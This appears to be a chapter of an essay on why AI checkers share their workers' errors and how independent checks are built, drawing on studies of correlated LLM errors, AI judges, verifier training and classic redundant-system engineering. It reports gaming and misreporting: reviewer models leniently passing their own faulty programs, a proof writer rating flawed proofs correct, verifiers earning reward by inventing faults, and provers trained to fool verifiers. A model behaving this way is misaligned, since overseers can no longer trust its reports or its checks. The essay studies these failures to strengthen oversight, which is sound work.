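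## Why a second opinion may repeat the first mistake

Rules about reporting and acting on warnings can help only if some agent notices the error. The more two agents' errors overlap, the less likely the second is to catch the first one's mistakes. The jury theorem and the earlier estimates of combined repair assumed that agents err independently.

Two systems err independently if the chance that both are wrong about a case equals the product of their error rates. If a researcher and a fact-checker each misread 10 per cent of studies and their errors are independent, they both misread 1 per cent of studies. That figure rises to 10 per cent if they always misread the same ones.

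### What people mean by "independent"

People often call a second opinion independent because of how it was set up, but the setup is a poor guide to whether its errors are independent of the first opinion's.

The transport office might run its fact-checker in a separate conversation so that the writer's reasoning can't sway it. But if both run on the same model, they may still misread the same ambiguous sentence. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers also worked in separate conversations and didn't know which model had written each program, yet three of them accepted their own faulty programs far more often than faulty programs from other models.

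The office might instead choose a model from another company. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared Google's text-unicorn with Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer. When both models got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 99.87 per cent of the time, although neither company has announced any connection between the two models.

Two agents can make the same error even when they read different sources. One might read a press release and the other a newspaper article that copied its figure from the press release, so any mistake in that figure would mislead both. Or one might use police records and the other hospital records, both correctly showing a fall from 40 injuries to 30. If both agents divide the drop of 10 by 30 instead of 40, both will report a fall of 33 per cent instead of 25 per cent.

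An agent can catch an error without all three kinds of separation. For example, a copy of the writer could notice that the 40 per cent figure was wrong if it opened the study.

### Hard tasks are enough to create overlap

Errors can overlap even if the worker and checker have nothing in common except that they find the same tasks hard. Let e(k) be the chance that the worker errs on task k, and m(k) the chance that the checker would accept that error. Suppose that, on any one task, chance alone decides whether each of them fails. An error then passes with probability e(k)m(k), and over all tasks

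average of e(k)m(k) = (average e) × (average m) + covariance of e and m

The covariance is the average of (e(k) − average e) × (m(k) − average m). It is positive if the checker is more likely to miss errors on the tasks where the worker is more likely to make them. Multiplying the two averages gives the right answer only when the covariance is zero.

In the following example, 90 per cent of tasks are easy and 10 per cent are hard.

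| Tasks | Share of tasks | Worker errs | Checker would miss the error | Error made and missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 90% | 2% | 5% | 0.1% |
| Hard | 10% | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| All | 100% | 7.8% | 12.5% | 4.9% |

If the two rates were independent, 7.8 per cent × 12.5 per cent, or about 1.0 per cent, of outputs would contain an error that passes. The true figure is 4.9 per cent, and the covariance accounts for the other 3.9 points.

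This also affects how to measure a detection rate. If researchers planted errors evenly across these tasks, the checker would catch 87.5 per cent of them. But it catches only 37 per cent of the worker's own errors, because most of those occur on hard tasks. The earlier one-pass formula remains correct as long as its detection rate is measured on the worker's own errors. The same effect may help explain why Huang and colleagues' Inspector undid planted errors so much better than natural ones.

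### Twenty-seven programs for one specification

Software engineers faced this problem long before language models. In N-version programming, which Chen and Avižienis proposed in 1978, several teams independently write programs to the same specification, in the hope that they will make different mistakes. The programs run side by side, and a voter adopts the majority's output.

By the mid-1980s, engineers were already using pairs of programs to check for errors. The Airbus A310's slat and flap control compared the outputs of two programs and disconnected if they differed too much. In a Swedish railway system, signals turned red if the outputs of two programs differed. This kind of comparison can't detect an error that both programs make.

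In 1986, Knight and Leveson reported a direct test in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the project, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be admitted. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on a million random inputs and compared its 241 results per input with those of a heavily tested reference program.

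Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9 per cent of the inputs. But two or more programs failed on the same input much more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and eight failed together on some inputs. The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble.

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) had already modelled such coincident errors mathematically. If two programs come from the same development process, each has the same chance e(k) of failing on input k, averaged over the programs that the process might produce. The covariance between their failures is then the variance of e(k), which is never negative. So unless every input is equally hard, the two programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were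 independent.

A later model by Littlewood and Miller allows the two programs to come from different processes. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) explains that the covariance can then be negative. If each process does well on the inputs that the other finds hard, the pair does better than it would if the two programs failed independently.

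*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the Knight and Leveson experiment with AI agents. Combining 23 models with three programming languages produced 69 programs, of which 48 passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the million inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Changing the language gave little protection. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed at least once, 81 failed on exactly the same inputs. A common mistake was to calculate the circle passing through three points when the specification required the smallest circle containing them.

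Voting still helped when Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three programs, cutting the average number of failures from 387 per program to 131 per group. Most of this gain came from outvoting one program that failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for over half of all failures. Judging by the published counts, another 18 programs probably shared a fault that appeared on the same 419 inputs. That fault was in 37.5 per cent of single programs, and at least two of the three members had it in 31 per cent of the groups, so voting did little to correct it.

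### How much do language models' errors overlap?

Kim, Garg and colleagues measured how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. The average was 60 per cent across 71 models on one leaderboard and 42 per cent across 349 models on another. Choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33 and 13 per cent. Even people answering independently would agree more often than that when one wrong option is especially tempting.

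Newer studies can report higher rates of shared error. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of questions, but a vote among 15 models was right on only 84.3 per cent. The best single model was right on 90.5 per cent.

A checker that solves the problem itself and compares answers will accept an error only if it makes the same one. If it is wrong on half of the questions that the worker gets wrong, and gives the same wrong answer as the worker in 60 per cent of those cases, it accepts 30 per cent of the worker's errors. On yes-or-no questions, two wrong answers always match.

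*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges favour models similar to themselves. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will agree on at least 81 per cent of questions even if their errors are unrelated, so the paper's measure of similarity subtracts the agreement expected by chance. It equals zero when models agree no more than their accuracy implies and one when they agree completely. Nine models then judged other models' free-text answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models more like themselves, even after controlling for the judged models' accuracy.

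In one example, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the small Qwen model got 41 per cent right and the Llama model 51 per cent.

### Does the overlap grow as models improve?

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same trend. Both studies used models that are now old, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer ones on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where zero means no association and one means they always err together. Among five small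 open models, it was 0.20.

Models with more correlated errors can still be wrong together less often. On Hossain and colleagues' averages for six frontier models, two of them would both be wrong about 5 or 6 per cent of the time, compared with about 16 per cent for two of the small models. But once one frontier model has erred, a second would repeat the error about half the time. A small model would repeat it about 43 per cent of the time, even though it is wrong three times as often overall. The drawback of using the small model as a checker is that it would also reject about a third of the frontier model's right choices, compared with 6 per cent for another frontier model.

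Part of the apparent growth in overlap could come from mistakes in the benchmarks. If 4 per cent of the reference answers are wrong, perfect models will all seem to err on the same 4 per cent of questions. As models improve, faulty reference answers account for a larger share of their apparent errors. Hossain and colleagues found that deliberately corrupting up to 10 per cent of the reference labels barely changed the correlation among their small judges, but those judges made many errors of their own, so the test is less reassuring for models that seem to be wrong only 8 per cent of the time.

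The overlap in errors also varies with the task. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.74 between Claude's and Gemini's errors in forecasting events, although a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026), which used a different measure covering 62 tasks, reports a correlation of 0.12 between a Claude and a Gemini model. An operator therefore can't assume that two models that make different mistakes on one kind of work will do so on another.

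Comparing models two at a time can also understate how often a whole group fails. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models, and all of the models failed on 17 of them, or 5.2 per cent. Statistical models fitted to the correlations between pairs predicted that this would happen on only 2.1 to 2.3 per cent of the problems. No vote among the 67 models could have solved any of the 17, though that is a small number of problems.

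### An error that every copy receives

Agents can also share an error because they all received it from another agent. If the transport office ran three writers instead of one, all three would receive the researcher's note, start from 40 per cent and predict 80 fewer injuries. Their unanimous vote would provide no evidence about the study.

Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, analyse a similar chain. One agent finds a chemical's page on a European regulator's website, a second turns the page into images, and a third reads off the hazard statements. They replaced the third agent with three different models and took a majority vote on each statement. The vote cannot remove an error that all three models receive from an earlier stage. If the first agent opens the page for the wrong chemical, all three will report the wrong chemical's hazards, even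 if they read the page accurately.

Suppose the earlier stages supply a wrong page 5 per cent of the time, and each reader misreads 10 per cent of correct pages. With one reader, the chain fails 14.5 per cent of the time. With three readers who err independently and decide by majority vote, it fails about 7.7 per cent of the time. Adding more readers can't bring the failure rate below 5 per cent. In the covariance formula, a wrong page is an extremely hard task that every reader is almost certain to fail.

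Tunctürk and colleagues argue this point from the structure of the chain. They did not test it, because they gave every model the correct saved pages. With those pages, the vote was wrong in one of 90 runs, although the three models made 37 errors between them. The best model made no errors, so the vote protected against the weaker models' errors but did not improve on the best model. The one wrong vote occurred when one model's answer never arrived and one of the other two left out a hazard statement.

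### When an overlapping checker is still worth having

One could object that none of this makes a second opinion useless, and the formula supports the objection. Without a checker, every error passes. With one, errors pass at a rate of (average e) × (average m) plus the covariance. The checker therefore catches something as long as

covariance < (average e) × (1 − average m)

In the example, the covariance is 3.9 points and the right-hand side is 6.8 points. The checker still catches errors in 2.9 per cent of outputs, which is 43 per cent of the rate expected if its errors were independent of the worker's. The condition fails only if the checker accepts every error the worker makes.

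A checker that catches errors can still do more harm than good if its false alarms lead the worker to spoil good work. Suppose the worker repairs half of the errors the checker flags and spoils a tenth of the correct outputs it flags, as in the first example of the one-pass model. With the true detection rate of 37 per cent, this checker does more good than harm only if its false alarm rate is below about 16 per cent. Someone who relied on the 87.5 per cent detection rate from planted errors would think a false alarm rate of up to 37 per cent was acceptable.

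Each further checker of the same kind adds less. A second checker with the same strengths and weaknesses as the first would lower the share of outputs with undetected errors from 4.9 to 3.8 per cent, whereas a fully independent one would lower it to about 0.1 per cent. Nearly all the errors that get past the first checker are on hard tasks, where a similar checker is weak too.

Premise 3 is therefore false for careless slips, which another worker has a good chance of catching. It is much closer to true for errors on tasks that all the workers find hard and errors that they all inherit. As peers remove the slips, these errors make up a growing share of what remains, so a group that seems to correct itself well at first may correct itself more slowly later.

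The same reasoning applies to an operator choosing a replacement for a failed checker. Suppose one candidate resembles the worker and has the miss rates in the table, averaging 12.5 per cent. Another misses 30 per cent of errors on easy and hard tasks alike. The first would look better on a general test but let errors through in 4.9 per cent of outputs, compared with 2.3 per cent for the second.

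Using the worker's own model as the replacement is particularly risky, because it may be lenient with its own errors, as three of Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers were. The evidence against using a different model from the same family is weaker. On a mixed set of questions, Chen found an average error correlation of 0.53 within families and 0.46 between them, but there was almost no difference on a harder set. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models. Choosing a replacement from another family is a sensible precaution, but it doesn't make the replacement independent.

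The operator would learn more by testing each candidate on errors that the workers have actually made. The test needs to include errors that the old checker missed and that users or later tests found, because the old checker's log contains only the errors it caught. A candidate with the same blind spots would do well on a test drawn only from that log.

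## How independent checkers are built

Premise 4 is that nothing else supplies a corrective signal once the checker is off. Whether that is true depends on where the group's verdicts come from. A verdict can come from running the work, applying a fixed rule to it, comparing it with a source, or having a trained model judge it. An outage at a model provider removes only the model's judgement. Tests and rules are ordinary programs that keep producing signals as long as something runs them.

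### Tests and proofs

A test runs a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one. It covers only the inputs its author thought of, and the expected output may be wrong. For example, outdated tests led one of Cuadron and Gupta's agents to put back an unwanted colon. If a reviewing model goes offline, tests stored with the code still work, though a worker or a script has to run them.

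A proof checker can verify a proof that a sorting function works on all lists, whereas a test might cover only 500 of them. One such checker is the kernel, the core program of Lean, a programming language in which people and language models write mathematical statements and their proofs. According to *Decodable but Not Faithful* (2026), the kernel either accepts a proof or the proof fails with an error.

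The kernel cannot check whether the statement is the one somebody needed. A sorting function that always returns an empty list meets the requirement that its output be in ascending order, so a valid proof of that requirement would not reveal the fault. In the transport briefing, Lean could confirm that a drop from 40 to 30 is 25 per cent, but not that the study reports those counts.

Formal proofs also take a lot of work. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) notes that AlphaProof, a system built to search for formal proofs, reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad but needed intensive computation. A year later, another such system solved five of the six problems. A group that already writes its proofs in Lean can still check them with Lean's kernel if its reviewing model fails, but a group that argues in English would first have to translate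 its arguments into Lean.

### Fixed rules at the handoffs

*Maat* (Elina, 2026) applies fixed rules to the messages between agents. Before the work starts, the operators record the workflow's constraints, such as the largest permitted discount or the customer's identity. Whenever one agent passes its output to the next, ordinary code compares the output with this record and can stop the run. In one demonstration, a pricing agent gave a 40 per cent discount where the contract allowed 10. Without Maat, the group issued the invoice because the arithmetic was correct. With Maat in place, the run was stopped at the handoff.

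Maat needs no language model to reach a verdict, so it would keep working if every model-based checker were switched off. But it doesn't catch a false statement that breaks no recorded rule.

Elina tested Maat on six simulated workflows with 6 to 15 agents each, all running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and corrupted some of the data the agents relied on. The first version of the paper claimed better results in all six. Elina withdrew that claim in the corrected version after finding that the scoring programs for three workflows counted every early stop by Maat as a prevented defect, whether or not anything was wrong.

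A manual review of all 94 stops in the 174 runs where Maat could intervene found that 58 had stopped a real defect, including 13 that Elina had not planted, one was a justified request for help, and 35 were false alarms. The table shows how Maat changed the average correctness score. An unexplained stop is one that could not be traced to a real defect using the corrected scoring rules.

| Workflow | Runs stopped | False alarms | Change, leaving out unexplained stops | Change, counting them as failures |
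|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business sales | 20 of 25 | 8 | +29.1% | −15.9% |
| Hospital triage | 22 of 25 | 17 | +11.1% | −60.8% |
| Software development | 7 of 25 | 3 | +0.8% | −23.1% |
| Process discovery | 5 of 30 | 0 | +7.7% | +7.7% |
| Online retail | 18 of 45 | 1 | +10.6% | +8.3% |
| Health insurance | 22 of 24 | 6 | +19.1% | −21.1% |

Leaving out the unexplained stops overstates how well Maat performed, because it removes the runs in which Maat did worst. For hospital triage, it also leaves only nine runs. Counting the stops as failures understates Maat's performance if a person reviews the stopped work and releases it. So whether Maat helped in four of the six workflows depends on what happens after a stop.

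The false alarms came from mistakes in the rules and the code around them. In 22 cases, a component meant to cut off failing agents carried its state over from earlier runs and switched Maat to its strictest setting. In eight, Maat treated a correctly empty answer, such as the allergy list of a patient with no allergies, as missing data. Elina has since fixed these faults and replayed the saved outputs, but has not reported a new live trial. Her company makes Maat and keeps its core code secret, so outsiders cannot repeat the whole experiment.

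In software development, Maat added almost nothing even on the generous measure, so switching it off there would do the group little harm. Elina attributes this small effect to the agents often going back to the original specification, which gave them less need of an outside check.

### Checks written for each task

Fixed rules require somebody to know in advance what to check. *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes VeriMAP, a system in which a language model decides this for each task. The model, called the planner, divides the task into parts and writes checks for each part, either as Python code or as instructions for a reviewing model. If an output fails any check, the agent tries again, up to three times by default. If it still fails, the planner writes a new plan.

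Xu and colleagues compared VeriMAP with two similar groups, one with no checker and one with a general-purpose model as reviewer. GPT-4.1 planned the work and the weaker GPT-4o-mini did it. Both models are now old. The last column gives the accuracy of a single GPT-4.1 agent with the same tools.

| Tasks | No checker | Model reviewer | Planner-written checks | One GPT-4.1 agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
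| Questions needing several sources | 67.0% | 77.6% | 78.2% | 68.4% |
| Short programs | 78.9% | 89.0% | 93.9% | 90.2% |
| Harder programs | 28.4% | 28.4% | 40.5% | 36.5% |
| School mathematics | 57.2% | 87.0% | 93.6% | 91.8% |
| Olympiad mathematics | 21.4% | 29.0% | 41.2% | 40.8% |

The group scored 36 points higher on school mathematics with planner-written checks than with none. This is weaker support for premise 1 than it appears, because GPT-4o-mini working alone scored 90.0 per cent on the same questions. Most of the errors the checks fixed therefore came from dividing up the task. An operator who lost the checks would do better to give the question to one agent than to let the unchecked group continue.

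The model reviewer made no difference on the harder programs, apparently because it never rejected a wrong one. Of these programs, 71.6 per cent were wrong, and the published rate of wrongly approved programs is also 71.6 per cent. With planner-written checks, that rate was 23.0 per cent, but the checks also rejected correct programs in 21.6 per cent of cases.

One olympiad problem shows what a specific check can add. The problem asked whether some value of x can never solve an equation, whatever the value of a. Both groups proposed 2 and −2 because those values made a denominator zero. The model reviewer confirmed that the denominator was zero and passed the answer. VeriMAP's check substituted both values into the original equation and showed that −2 always solves it, so the agent corrected its answer to 2 alone.

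VeriMAP's main weakness is that the same planner writes both the instructions and the checks. If it misunderstands the task, the checks may pass faulty work because they contain the same mistake. Checking can also lower accuracy. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the planner, the group correctly answered 64.6 per cent of the questions needing several sources, compared with 74.2 per cent without a checker. If the reviewing model fails, the Python checks still run, but the ones in English do not. VeriMAP wrote about 14 Python checks for each of the harder programs but only one for every four of the questions needing several sources, so an outage would leave the questions with far fewer working checks.

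### Comparing claims with sources

Checkers such as the transport group's fact-checker and Waites's Corroborator compare the work with documents. They find the relevant passage and then decide whether it supports the claim. Ordinary code can do both if the claim is an exact value and the source is a database, but if the source is prose, a model usually has to judge whether it supports the claim.

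This kind of checking cannot detect a mistake in the source or an important study that nobody retrieved. It also has trouble with conclusions that appear in no source, such as the 80 fewer injuries in the briefing. When the checker is off, the documents are still available, but they can't expose an error until somebody opens them. Giving the transport group's writer the study in advance would be an easy precaution.

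Premise 4 is therefore false for groups whose work must pass tests or exact rules that run automatically. It is closer to true for groups that write reports and advice, where most errors break no rule and only a reader would notice them.

### Training a model to check, or to be checkable

When no program can determine whether the work is correct, a person or a model has to check it. Training can make a model better at checking and can also make the workers' output easier to check.

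In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two models in turns. They told the larger model, the prover, to give correct solutions to school mathematics problems in some cases and wrong but convincing ones in others. The smaller model, the verifier, learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones, using the known answers. The prover earned more reward when it followed its instructions and convinced the verifier.

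The ideal result is complete and sound. Completeness means that the helpful prover always gives correct solutions and the verifier accepts them. Soundness means that the verifier rejects every wrong solution from any prover of the same kind. Kirchner and colleagues aimed only to approximate both. During training, the verifiers became harder to fool. People working under time pressure also got better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at spotting errors in the deceptive ones.

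Making solutions easier to check reduced accuracy. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) reports that the prover reached 60 per cent accuracy, compared with 80 per cent for a model trained only to be correct. The paper reports avoiding this loss by leaving the solver unchanged and training a separate model to rewrite the solver's solutions so they are easy to check.

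*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that these games have mainly been used for training. The verifier need not run while the prover is in use, so there may be nothing to switch off, and the prover still writes solutions that a person or a small replacement model can check more easily. By contrast, in the Self-Proving Models of Amit and colleagues, which the same paper describes, a fixed verifier questions the model about each answer during use. *Trust but Verify* (2026) also has models question one another during use, to decide which answers to withhold. Both safeguards stop working when the verifier is switched off.

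*Verify to Amplify* (2026) points out that a checker changes the reasoning it will later judge, because workers respond to its feedback. A replacement trained only on old transcripts might therefore do worse once workers start responding to it.

### Loops in mathematics, and a checker for the checker

Some mathematical systems repeat a cycle in which one model writes a proof, a verifier lists its faults, and a model revises it. To build one such system, DeepSeekMath-V2, Shao and colleagues first trained a verifier on proofs scored by mathematicians. A proof scored 1 if it was complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it was sound but had minor errors, and 0 if it was fundamentally flawed. The researchers then trained a proof writer with rewards from the verifier.

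When the untrained writer had to write a proof and assess it in one go, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when the verifier easily found flaws. Shao and colleagues therefore made honest self-assessment part of its reward. In the final system, one model both writes and verifies. For the hardest problems, it starts with 64 proofs and writes 64 reviews of each. It then revises the best proofs using the reviews, and repeats this up to 16 times or until a proof passes all 64 reviews. Human experts judged that the system had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

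Shao and colleagues report no results for this loop without its verifier. The closest comparison is between a single attempt and one followed by up to seven rounds of self-review and revision, which improved the proofs substantially. But the extra rounds also gave the writer more attempts, and the project's own verifier judged the improvement. The writer does seem to have learned some of the verifier's skill in training, so it could still review its own work if an external verifier failed, though it might also share the verifier's blind spots.

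The training also let a verifier earn full reward for giving a flawed proof the right score while inventing faults. A worker who received such a review would waste effort on imaginary errors and leave the real ones in place. Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second verifier to judge whether the faults in a review exist and justify the score. When its judgement was added to the reward, the average quality of the reviews rose from 0.85 to 0.96, but the proof scores were no more accurate than before. Because the second verifier also supplied the quality ratings, part of the rise may come from the first verifier learning to satisfy it.

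Checking a reported fault is easier than finding one, so a second verifier need not be more capable than the first. But it can only reject faults that the first verifier reported, not catch errors that the first missed. To catch those, Shao and colleagues rely on many separate reviews of each proof, which help less if all the reviews tend to miss the same errors.

### A predictor without goals

Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a different kind of model checker in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would form theories that explain the data and answer questions with probabilities. Because it would have no goals to pursue and no stake in the outcome, it should have no reason to approve bad work. As a safeguard, it would estimate how likely an agent's proposed action is to cause harm, and other software would block the action if the probability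 was too high.

Having no goals does not make the predictor's errors independent of the agent's. If both learned from the same misleading text, both could misjudge the same action. The predictor would also need to understand the agent's plans well enough to foresee their results, which may be about as hard as building the agent. To guard against rare disasters, it would have to distinguish very small probabilities reliably. People could also turn it into part of an agent by letting a program choose actions based on its predictions. The proposal is a research plan and includes no measured detection rate.

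### Why a simple checker can beat a clever one

*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) gives a mathematical reason to prefer a simple checker. One example is the protection system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The main system has about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that it has no faults. The backup is hard-wired and much simpler. Either can shut down the reactor.

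If both systems were complex, engineers could not simply multiply their failure rates, because of the covariance between their errors. Littlewood and Rushby instead ask how likely the simple system is to be imperfect, meaning that there is at least one case on which it would fail. Let pA be the probability that the complex system fails on a given case, and pB the probability that the simple one is imperfect. Both can fail together only if the complex system fails and the simple one is imperfect. On the pessimistic assumption that an imperfect backup fails whenever the main system does,

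probability that both fail ≤ pA × pB

The probability that the complex system fails can be multiplied by the probability that the simple system has a flaw. A hard case makes the complex system more likely to fail, but it does not change whether the simple system is flawed.

In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, the worker erred on 7.8 per cent of tasks, the checker missed 12.5 per cent of errors on average, and 4.9 per cent of outputs contained an error that passed. If the checker is instead simple and has a 12.5 per cent chance of containing any flaw, the bound on errors that pass is 1.0 per cent, with no covariance to add. But this is an average over the checkers that might have been built. Most likely no errors pass, but if the checker is flawed, the errors on all 7.8 per cent of tasks might.

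Faults common to both systems, such as a misunderstood requirement, need a separate term in the calculation. In Littlewood and Rushby's illustration, the complex system fails once in 1,000 cases, the simple one has a 1 in 100 chance of being imperfect, and the chance of a common fault is 1 in 100,000. The total chance of failure is about 2 in 100,000, half of it from the common fault. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues later extended the approach to "quasi-perfect" backups, which fail too rarely to matter in practice (*Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*).

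The result applies only to errors that the simple checker is designed to catch. If its rules cover half of the worker's errors, the other half get through, and the total could be as high as 4.4 per cent, only slightly below the complex checker's 4.9. Simple checkers are therefore better for payments, identities and calculations, but checking a report's reasoning still requires reading it.

A rule can also work as designed and still be wrong. In 1997, a monitor on an American Airlines flight treated any roll faster than 40 degrees a second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was rolling that fast. The monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby analyse false alarms separately for this reason. A single failure in final testing rules out a claim of perfection, and by that standard Maat's 35 false alarms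 rule it out for the version Elina tested.

### Two layers

Suppose a group uses a test suite that catches 80 per cent of errors and a model reviewer that catches 50 per cent. Out of 1,000 errors, the tests catch 800 and the reviewer, if it errs independently, catches 100 of the remaining 200, so 10 per cent get through. That share rises to 50 per cent if the group loses the tests and 20 per cent if it loses the reviewer.

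Suppose tests catch 800 of 1,000 errors, and a reviewer then catches 100 of the 200 that remain. The reviewer would be credited with only 100 of the 900 catches, yet it would catch 500 errors if the tests failed. Counting catches therefore understates how useful a layer is as a backup. Now suppose the reviewer still catches half of all errors but misses everything the tests miss. With both on, 20 per cent of errors get through, and removing the reviewer appears to make no difference. But it would still catch half of all errors if the tests went down.

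The layers must also be able to work separately. In 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 stopped over Europe because their tanks had run dry while others still held plenty of fuel. The computer that moved fuel between tanks could not send its commands. A separate component monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that component's low-fuel alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers wanted to avoid false alarms. Two model reviewers from the same provider have a similar weakness, because one outage can disable both.

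### Every handoff, or only the final answer

Checking each handoff catches an error before other agents build on it. In the insurance simulation, Maat stopped a €1,310 payout before it reached the payment agent, because the policy allowed only €810. A check on the finished work might have come after the money had gone. Stopping early also saves computation. In the four workflows where Maat clearly affected cost, it cut spending on model calls by 17 to 53 per cent, excluding the unexplained stops. A final check may also miss faults along the way, because a correct answer can come from flawed reasoning, as Shao and colleagues note.

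Checking every handoff makes false alarms more likely, however. If each check wrongly stops 2 per cent of correct handoffs, independently of the others, a faultless run with ten handoffs has an 18 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. With a single check at the end, the chance is 2 per cent. Checks on separate parts can also miss a problem with the whole, such as two sections that contradict each other.

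The transport group could use both. A rule at the first handoff could require the researcher to enter the two injury counts along with the percentage. Ordinary code would then reject 40 per cent as the size of the fall from 40 to 30, even with the fact-checker off, and the writer would not predict 80 fewer injuries. The rule would not catch a miscopied count. It also could not judge whether one town's experience applies to a city, so somebody would still have to read the finished briefing.

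## Groups designed to work without a central checker

Tests, fixed rules and source documents can correct a group without relying on the workers' own judgement. The group's structure can also provide a corrective signal. If several units do the same step, a difference between their outputs reveals an error, and an ordinary program can detect that difference without knowing the right answer. Long before language models existed, engineers and mathematicians worked out when this is enough to correct errors. Their results hold only under stated conditions, so premise 4 depends on whether groups of language models meet those conditions.

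### Restoring the signal at every stage

In the lectures *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* (1952), published in 1956, the mathematician John von Neumann described how a machine could compute reliably when any of its parts might fail. The machine carries several copies of each signal. After every stage of the computation, a set of components he called a restoring organ takes majority votes among the copies. The restoring organ consists of the same unreliable parts as the rest of the machine, so there is no trusted checker.

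Suppose a component receives three copies of a signal, each independently wrong with probability x, and outputs the majority. The majority is wrong with probability 3x² − 2x³. The component then malfunctions and outputs the opposite with probability ε, so its output is wrong with probability

ε + (1 − 2ε)(3x² − 2x³)

If ε is 5 per cent and 20 per cent of the incoming copies are wrong, 14.4 per cent are wrong after one stage and 10.0 per cent after two. With more stages, the error rate settles at 5.9 per cent. If ε is 20 per cent, the error rate rises from 20 per cent to 26 and then 30, and approaches 50 per cent, where the signal carries no information. The threshold for ε is one sixth because, near 50 per cent, each stage multiplies the error rate's distance from 50 per cent by 1.5(1 − 2ε), which is greater than 1 only if ε is below one sixth.

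This is the threshold for preserving a signal. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) distinguishes it from the threshold for computing with the signal, which also depends on the computing components.

Giving every component three separate copies of everything before it would make the machine enormous, so von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and randomly mixed the wires before each vote. For a circuit with N components, the number of copies needed is proportional to log N, according to *Probabilistic cellular automata with Andrei Toom* (2023). The final output is still wrong about as often as a single component, because nothing corrects the last component.

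The proof assumes that components fail independently, and with the same probability whatever their inputs. Language models violate the first condition when they misread the same sentence, and the second when an earlier error makes them more likely to make another. But a group might come close enough to meeting both conditions if its steps are small and each agent sees very little of what came before.

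### A vote at each of a million steps

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes such a group, called MAKER. Its task was the 20-disk Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each agent works out a single move from the current position. The system collects answers for that move until one has k more votes than any other, then adopts it. It also discards badly formatted answers, because formatting mistakes often accompany reasoning mistakes.

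If an agent is right with probability p and only one wrong answer competes, the right answer wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If p is 99 per cent, a single agent would almost certainly fail within the first thousand moves. Requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34 per cent chance of completing all the moves without an error, and requiring a lead of four gives about a 99 per cent chance. Meyerson and colleagues report that MAKER completed the puzzle without an error, using relatively small models without extended reasoning.

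The voting works only if the right answer is the most likely one at every step. Meyerson and colleagues also chose a task that divides into known steps, with answers a program can compare exactly. They acknowledge that a program could solve the whole puzzle. The experiment therefore tests error correction rather than the models' usefulness.

*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes voting at each step for business tasks, and assumes that errors are independent because each run uses a different random seed. A new seed changes the random choices a model makes as it writes, but not what it has learned. If a model misreads one step in 100 the same way with every seed, voting can't correct those errors, and 63 per cent of 100-step runs will contain at least one, however many agents vote. *Cognitive Cells* (2026), by contrast, calls copies of one model a maximally correlated ensemble. MAKER could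 not have succeeded if its agents had been maximally correlated, so the correlation must depend on the task.

### Units that test one another

Majority voting requires several units to do the same work. In 1967, Preparata, Metze and Chien described a system whose units do different work but test one another for faults. A sound unit's test results are always correct, while a faulty unit's may be right or wrong. *Hybrid Fault diagnosis capability analysis of Hypercubes* (2017) explains that the model also assumes faults are permanent.

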